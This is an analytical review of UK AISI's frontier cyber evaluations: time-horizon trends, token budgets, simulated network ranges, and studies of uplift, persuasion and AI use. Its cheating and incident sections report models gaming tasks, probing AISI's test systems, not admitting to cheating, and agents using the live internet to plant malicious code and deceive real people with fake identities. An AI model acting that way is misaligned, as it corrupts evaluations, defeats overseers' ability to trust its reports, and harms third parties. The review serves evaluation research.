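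AISI also checked whether the trend depended on any one model. When single models were left out, the estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. In the 16-minute illustration, the horizon after a year would be between 84 and 122 minutes. This is reassuring given how few models the trend rests on, but the range is not a full margin of error because AISI used the same tasks throughout.

The choice of tasks can matter at least as much. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, removing some and correcting others. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR considers the new set better and thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. AISI's results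 could easily be affected in the same way, since each of its six longest tasks provides a sixth of the evidence at that length.

The method also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated METR's horizons with a more flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Models could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian studied software tasks, and AISI's cyber tasks may differ. If they don't, some of the early doublings took little improvement in ability, and later ones at the same speed would represent more progress.

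Saturation is the most pressing problem, because it affects the newest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. To estimate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model's success rate to drop below 80%. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and the institute says its tasks are too short to show how sharply these models' reliability would fall beyond that. The data can show that the models improved a great deal, but put only a weak upper limit on how much.

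METR ran into the same limit and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at a doubling time of four months.

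### How token budgets change the trend

AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their horizons. But the capped horizons understate what the models can do. AISI had already found in March 2026 that higher token limits raised success rates on cyber tasks, and that newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

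The summer study, *More compute, more capability*, measured how much the token budget affects the trend. AISI estimated models' 80% horizons on cyber tasks at different budgets. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around four hours with 50 million. At the current frontier, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

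AISI did not give a doubling time for that steeper trend. If "steeper" refers to the number of doublings per month, a doubling time of 4.7 months at the small budget would fall to about 2.9 months at the large one. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because AISI calculated the 4.7 months from a different group of models.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in the set took 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI had since added longer tasks. In the summer study, AISI used a different statistical fit that penalizes extreme curves. Such a fit can produce an estimate even when a model succeeds at nearly every task, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

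A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks because those tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a human needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The number of tokens rose with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At a power of 1, an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, imply a much steeper rise, so they are a poor guide to how many tokens a particular task needs.

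A model that fails a long task under a small token cap may simply have run out of tokens. One of AISI's cyber ranges simulates a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no level at which extra computing power stopped helping.

Larger token budgets help on some tasks but not others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. Cyber security is therefore one of the areas where a low token cap most understates what agents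 can do.

A fixed small cap shows how much more models can do with the same number of tokens, which is useful for tracking progress over several years. The larger budget is a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do today, and falling prices will make it affordable to more people. AISI now recommends reporting results across a range of budgets, which would let readers see both.

### Scaffolds have a similar effect

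Better software around the model, called a scaffold, can also change the results. In the Trends Report, AISI used SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, to compare models in a simple scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built. The outside agents did reliably better. The gap was largest in late 2024, when their scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Even a newer, stronger model in the simple scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation.

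The gap had narrowed by the time of the report. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the test had become too easy, or developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the latest models.

In cyber security, AISI's improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate on development tasks with about 13% of the tokens its ordinary scaffold needed. Keeping the token cap constant is therefore not enough to make results comparable over time. AISI used a simple scaffold to estimate its time horizons, which helps comparisons but is another reason to treat the horizons as underestimates.

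Even a routine change of testing software can affect a model's score. When METR moved its tests to Inspect, a testing framework developed by AISI, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower on the same tasks. The task-length estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, a change well within the margin of error for a single model.

### Do other estimates agree?

METR's software tasks are the closest comparison. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 at 80% success, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cyber security with help from ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety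 researchers find*.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber security | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber security | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's data | Mostly software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | Since 2019 | 6.4 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
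| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber security | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Cyber security | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

Estimated doubling times for recent years range from about three to six months, and both METR and Lyptus found that they were shorter than over the whole period since 2019. This supports AISI's finding of rapid growth, but the estimates are not fully independent because all three organisations use METR's method and test many of the same models. A flaw in that method, such as the assumption about length and difficulty that Fithian questioned, could affect all the estimates. However, the tasks differ, and AISI and Lyptus each drew on their own cyber experts.

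The estimates agree much less about how long a task a particular model can do than about doubling times. Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly three hours, with a budget of two million tokens, while METR put it at about 12 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses machine-learning tasks and a language model's predictions of how long people would need, estimates 37.7 hours for the same model. Yet its doubling time, 4.8 months, is almost the same as AISI's. A horizon therefore means little without the tasks and token budget used to measure it, and policymakers should not read "12 hours" as meaning that a model could take over a 12-hour working day.

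The gap may be wider for ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from the extrapolations, which convert scores on another index into METR's units. The comparison still gives a strong reason not to apply a benchmark horizon directly to a company's research.

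In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarised press coverage of them. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Success is much clearer in AISI's narrow cyber tasks, because a model can usually tell whether it has broken into a system and a program can check the flag. The doubling time for these tasks is therefore good evidence about similar work, but much weaker evidence about work in which success is hard to define.

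## Simulated network attacks and problems in testing

Each of AISI's narrow cyber tasks involves a small, self-contained system, even if the task would take an expert a long time. Someone attacking a company has to move through a whole network, keep track of what they learned from each machine and recover from mistakes. AISI tests these abilities with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long chain of steps.

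AISI began by adapting public hacking puzzles. It then built its own ranges because, according to Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. Companies such as Wiz and Vals AI have also produced new tests, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), which quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months".

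### Steps, flags and full completions

The range AISI has reported on most is "The Last Ones", which simulates the 20-hour attack mentioned earlier. The attack has 32 steps, and the simulated company network has about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network, so AISI does not test whether it could get in from outside.

AISI reports how many steps models complete on average, how many flags they capture, and how often they finish the whole attack. The average number of steps reflects partial success, so it can show improvement long before any model finishes. But some steps are much harder than others, and a model that completes five more easy steps may be no closer to getting past the obstacle that stops it. Full completions are easier to interpret, but they don't distinguish a run that fails at the last step from one that fails at the first.

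Completions can also change suddenly. Suppose a model has the same independent chance, p, of getting past each of the 32 steps. Its chance of finishing is then:

probability of completing the range = p^32

The model needs a p of about 96.3% to finish three attempts in ten and about 98.4% to finish six in ten, so a rise of about two percentage points at each step is enough to double the completion rate. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can often retry a failed step, but the calculation helps to explain why completions can stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

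### From the first flag to the whole network

AISI's December 2025 Trends Report said that models mostly reached only the first of nine flags. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it by the end of that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

| Reported | Model | Range | Full completions |
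|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
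| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. Three completions out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six out of ten are compatible with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, chance could have produced a gap of three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

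The newer version was a later checkpoint of the same model. AISI concluded that large jumps in capability do not always require a new release. This complicates trend charts that plot one point per model, because each point depends on which version the developer supplied and when.

AISI had only two ranges at the time, so it did not use them to estimate time horizons. The 4.7-month doubling time is therefore not based on the range results, although they also suggest that capabilities are improving quickly. In the range tests, AISI also let models use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap for its time-horizon estimates.

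### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the next range, a simulated company network that was supposed to remain a useful test for some time. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months working on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, reviewed the design.

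Both of the newer OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs instead of 12 because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Henry de Zoete of AISI wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Constantin reports that the models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A model can sometimes do well on a planted weakness by recognising a familiar kind of puzzle, but this is a less plausible explanation for success when the network's builders had not planned a solution.

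The number of completed runs no longer distinguishes the two newer models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Time and cost are less stable measures than success rate, since a developer can change its prices or speed up its servers without improving the model. Even so, a fall of about 60% in both matters to a government that wants to know how many people could afford such an attack.

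Results from another tester, Irregular, show why AISI needed ranges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network-attack challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On AISI's Zero Energy range, one of these models solved every completed run and the other solved none. The two organisations used different tasks and conditions, so the comparison is rough, but short tasks had clearly become too easy to separate these models.

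### What a simulated network leaves unproved

The ranges AISI used in the spring had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and cut off its access. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once they were inside, but not how long either model could keep operating if someone tried to stop it.

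This objection applies less to Zero Energy, because the network follows many of the practices security experts recommend. But all 23 successful runs were against that one network. They are good evidence that the two models can reliably defeat it, and much weaker evidence about what share of well-protected networks the models could defeat. AISI would need many different networks to estimate that share, and each could take months to build.

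A simulated network with no planted weakness can still contain its builders' mistakes. Constantin reports a misconfiguration in the Zero Energy test. Real networks contain mistakes too, so an attack that depends on one can be realistic, but that dependence makes a second hardened range more valuable.

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It judged that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This result is compatible with AISI's because the targets were different and "hardened" has no agreed scale. Irregular also found almost no progress on evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If real defenders respond to alerts, these evasion scores may show the models' remaining weaknesses better than another perfect score in a simulation.

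Finally, AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure the most a model can do, but, as AISI makes clear in its report, the results do not show what a member of the public could get the released version to do.

### Cheating

A model can capture a flag without doing what the testers wanted to measure. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside a task's scope or against its rules. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Common examples include searching the internet for the solution, probing the test software for the answer, and attacking a system that is not the target.

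In July 2026 AISI published a study of cheating by five models on its cyber tasks. Another AI model read the records of their runs and flagged suspicious actions. All five had attempted to cheat without being prompted. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs for each model.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
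| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Together these come to about 260 attempts in 2,375 runs, or 11%. AISI treats the rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods explain much of the difference in rates. The study covered only five models from two companies, so it could hardly have detected a modest link.

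The effect on a score depends on how often cheating works and how hard the tasks are. Suppose a model honestly solves a share s of its runs, attempts to cheat in a share c of the rest, and gets away with it in a fraction f of those attempts. Then:

measured score = s + (1 − s) × c × f

The worst case is f = 1, where every cheating attempt succeeds and goes undetected. At GPT-5.4's cheating rate of 14.1%, a true score of 80% would then appear as 83%, and a true score of 5% as 18%. Undetected cheating therefore inflates scores most on the hardest tasks, where a few successes can look like a new capability. It could also lengthen a model's measured time horizon, especially if models cheat more when they cannot find an honest solution.

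Cheating can distort results even when testers catch it. If they count those runs as failures, the score may be too low, because the model might have found a legitimate solution if the shortcut had not been available. If they discard the runs, the remaining tasks may be unrepresentative. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in the worst case it can make results unusable.

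AISI relies on people reviewing the records to support its assurance that cheating has not inflated its published scores. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention cheating, and in some cases it discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model went ahead. Reviewers therefore have to check what the model did, but nobody can read all of a 100-million-token run. For long cyber range tests, the assurance probably depends on software to find the passages worth reading. AISI says such methods may work less well as models improve.

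### Agents that acted outside the test

The July study also included a near miss. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August 2026, describes a more serious problem that arose from a test of seven models on two cyber ranges. On 28 July, a week after AISI published the earlier account, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Investigators found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

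In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people, and one left public offers of help that later agents found and used. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented harm.

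Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates, about 21% and 3% of runs, are poor estimates of how the models would behave elsewhere. Later agents had material from earlier ones to build on, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

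AISI had made the behaviour easier by switching off the developers' misuse filters and deliberately giving the agents internet access, so the agents did not have to break out of the test environment. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits, but AISI says the instructions did not specifically forbid using the open internet against other people or deceiving them. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable, and that it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. The unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

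Some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended and nobody had told them to deceive people, so the setup does not fully explain their behaviour. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

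AISI has continued to study the question in safer conditions. In its September evaluation, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An October post examines why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Researchers can repeat a simulated test without endangering anyone, but it is again unclear whether the model treats the situation as real.

### The pause and the trend

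After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most testing. With support from the NCSC, AISI had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs tests and their environments. AISI calls this the first phase of the work.

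The announcement came about nine weeks after the alert. If time horizons had kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would have grown by about 37% in that time. During the pause, OpenAI also launched a major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*), but AISI did not publish the model's Zero Energy results until 1 December.

This kind of delay does little damage to a historical chart, because AISI plots models by release date and can still place a late result correctly if it can get the same version of the model. The delay matters much more to a government that wants early warning. A best-so-far line would have stayed flat through September because AISI was not running the tests that could raise it, and a reader could have mistaken that for a slowdown.

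The new safeguards also make results harder to compare over time. Agents with restricted internet access may score lower because they lack useful tools, or get more accurate scores because they have fewer chances to cheat, so a change between July and November could come partly from the test conditions. AISI can check this by running older models again under the new rules. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy partly serves that purpose, since the older model's failure makes it unlikely that the range was easy. But AISI has not reported how GPT-6 Astra does on The Last Ones, which would connect the new results to those from the spring.

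Earlier results may also change. AISI said in August that it was auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. The Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's models, and AISI expects to test other companies' models.

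## Studies of people and of AI in use

A model can answer a hard question well without making the user more capable, because the user still has to know what to ask, notice a wrong answer and, in a laboratory, carry out the advice by hand. Test scores don't measure whether users can do these things, and AISI's Trends Report tries to fill some of this gap with studies of people and records of how they use AI. The evidence includes experiments, which can show that AI caused a change; surveys, which show how common a kind of use is; and counts of published software, which show only what is available.

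### Help for people without training

An uplift study compares people who have an AI model's help with people who do not. AISI had non-experts write a protocol for a biological procedure. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are not probabilities. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). A 10% success rate therefore means odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 0.52, and converting back gives 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or about 34%. Success would be 3.4 times as likely, not 4.7 times. The difference grows as the starting rate rises:

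| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with AI | Range from the confidence interval | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% to 7% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 55% to 77% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 |

AISI's Trends Report does not give the two groups' success rates, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the actual result. Any of these increases would be a real benefit, but a government would worry about different things if AI raised novices' success rate from 1% to 5% than if it raised it from 50% to 82%.

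Researchers also confuse odds ratios with ratios of accuracy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. On that study's long-form benchmark, novices scored about the same with AI as without. AISI's study also used a long written task, which is one more reason to want its full results.

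A comparison like AISI's can show that AI caused the improvement if the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, but AISI does not mention random assignment for this study. The study also used a written plan as its outcome, and writing a workable plan is only part of doing the work.

AISI says that in its internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It reports no success rates or comparison group. The link is only weak evidence that heavier use led to success, because determined people may both ask more and succeed more, and people who get further have more to ask about. AISI said it aimed to release more of these results, but its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no laboratory study of novices.

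*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent trial with the comparison group that AISI's account lacks. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

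Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a large effect in either direction. The AI group got further, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that novices with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also checked whether heavier AI use predicted success on one of the tasks, and found no clear link.

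These results are compatible with AISI's, because a model may help a great deal with a plan and much less with the skills that people normally learn by practice. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released better ones by the time its results came out in February 2026. Long trials with people will always have this problem, so they are more useful for checking test scores than for tracking the newest models.

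### Persuasion

Researchers can only measure persuasion by testing it on people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* on 4 December, reports the experiments that AISI summarises in the Trends Report. The researchers had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to one of 19 models, and rate it again. They told the models to argue for a set position, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They assigned participants to treatments at random, so the differences between groups show what the treatments caused.

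Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. Changes developers made after initial training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

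Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, similar to the older GPT-4o's. That result may matter most to a security agency, because it means someone with modest resources could build a persuasive system. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry, added less than one point.

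The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and fact-checking found that 81% of their claims were accurate overall. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better.

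AISI's summary is less careful than the paper in two places. AISI says that larger models are more persuasive, both among open models that the researchers trained uniformly and among models that companies had finished training themselves. For the companies' models, the paper estimated an increase of only 0.3 points per tenfold increase in size, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so it found no reliable relationship. AISI also lists size as one of the things that make models less accurate, but the larger uniformly trained models were more accurate. The evidence for a loss of accuracy concerns the instructions and the later training.

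*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that AISI researchers co-wrote, compares models with 56 elite debaters. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare for about eight hours each and offered them bonuses for success. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its lead over debaters who had since been coached disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds. This expert baseline is much better documented than the one AISI used for its biology and chemistry questions, since readers know who the experts were, how they prepared and what they stood to earn.

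The size of an immediate effect can mislead. In the same study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI also raised more than three times as much as professional fundraisers in real donations to a charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. People in these experiments had agreed to take part and typically talked with the persuaders for around 10 to 14 minutes, which may be longer than most voters would spend with a political chatbot.

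### Voters and chatbots

In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election to find out how many used AI for political information. About 41% of the sample used chatbots, and 32% of those users had asked about current affairs or politics, which comes to 13% of eligible voters.

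AISI's Trends Report describes this as research on election topics in the week before the vote. The survey question covered the previous four weeks and "UK current affairs or political issues", a category that included the election but was much wider. When respondents picked their sources of political information from a list, only 9% chose chatbots. The 13% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of people who had asked a chatbot something political in the past month, but it is probably too high for the share who used one to help decide their vote.

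It is also out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots in June 2026, up from a third in 2024. Surveys may also miss some use, because people who read an AI-written summary above their search results may not count themselves as users. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) refers only to voters who "knowingly" turn to chatbots for political information.

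Luettgau and colleagues then tested how such use affects people's knowledge. In the main trial, 1,147 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the gains were about the same. AISI calls them "virtually identical" in the Trends Report.

The data do not quite show that the difference between chatbots and search is negligible. On the researchers' statistical scale, doing any research had a benefit of 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. The plausible range for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, well beyond the ±0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. The results are therefore consistent with an advantage for chatbots half as large as the whole benefit of research, or with a smaller disadvantage. The trial is still good evidence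 against the main fear, a large loss of knowledge.

The persuasion experiments measured opinions, while these trials measured belief in factual statements, which may help explain why their findings seem to conflict. In a separate trial, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive and again found no harm to knowledge, but they also told it to use only accurate information, which removes much of the danger. AISI's heading refers to "real-world settings", although the researchers recruited participants online and assigned their topics. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* gives a fuller account of the limits, which include the short sessions, the single country and the small number of models.

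### Emotional support

AISI also surveyed 2,028 people, chosen to match the British census, about using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. Of these, 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way for the 33% figure and about one for the 4% figure.

A survey like this can show how common a use is, but not how it affects people. In the summary of the Trends Report, AISI cites the 33% figure directly after saying that it had seen "early signs of emotional impact on users". That 33% could include someone who once asked a chatbot for advice after an argument, and who may have benefited. The 4% who use AI this way every day are more relevant to dependence, but they were only about 80 people in the sample.

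AISI looked for evidence of dependence in posts on a Reddit forum about AI companions during service outages. During one outage, the forum received more than 30 times its usual number of posts per hour, and many described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. Given the timing, the outage probably caused the surge. However, people who post on such a forum are probably among the most attached users, and an outage at any popular service produces complaints. AISI mentions having run large randomised trials on human–AI interaction, which could show whether AI companionship causes harm, but gives none of their results in this part of the report.

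### Tools that let agents act

AISI's evidence on AI in finance comes from listings of MCP servers, small programs that developers use to connect agents to outside services. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard released in November 2024. Each server offers an agent one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar or sending a payment. AISI sorted more than 1,000 finance servers into five levels of autonomy and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions.

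That shows which tools developers had made available, but not whether anyone used them. AISI also did not check that the tools worked as advertised. The summary of the Trends Report nevertheless says that people increasingly entrust agents with "high-stakes activities such as asset transfers".

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) extended the work for AISI to 177,436 tools of all kinds and added download figures for about a fifth of the servers. Tools that let an agent change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

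The total number of tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payments do not seem to have taken a larger share of the market. Some of the growth must also come from the spread of a standard that was only a few months old when the count began. Downloads reflect use more closely than listings do, but Stein warns that they record installations and may mostly show what developers are trying out. The method also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, which overweights servers with many tools.

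The counts could also miss the most important activity. An agent that controls a web browser can make a payment through an ordinary banking page without any payment tool, and such general-purpose tools had grown to half of downloads. The Bank of England, which worked with AISI on the project, would need transaction records to learn how much money agents move.

### Do these figures belong in a report on capabilities?

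AISI says it chose social effects that are "closely coupled with capability progress" and left out more diffuse ones, such as economic effects. The uplift and persuasion experiments clearly meet that standard. They measure what a model can do when a person is part of the task, and researchers can repeat them with each new generation of models.

The surveys and tool counts are harder to justify on those grounds. The number of people who confide in a chatbot can double because a company adds one to a popular app, even if models can do nothing new, and it can stay flat while models improve. A single survey cannot show a trend, but its result can look like part of one when it is placed beside charts of rising test scores.

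Such figures are still worth collecting. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. If AI's effect shrinks to about two points within months, its influence on an election depends heavily on how many voters talk to it and how often, which tests of a model cannot measure. The usage figures would be most useful in a separate part of the report, with the same questions repeated every year. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no repeat of either survey, so the tool counts are the only one of these usage measures that AISI has turned into a series.

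## Comparisons between open and closed models and between countries

A capability can reach many more people once an open-weight model has it. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block requests or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Governments therefore want to know how soon open models catch up, and the reports usually give this lag in months. Because the leading closed models are American and most of the leading open ones are Chinese, people also use the lag to judge the competition between the two countries.

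### Counting the months

In the Trends Report, AISI starts from a leading closed model and looks for the first open model to reach its score:

lag = release date of the first open model to score at least as high − release date of the closed model

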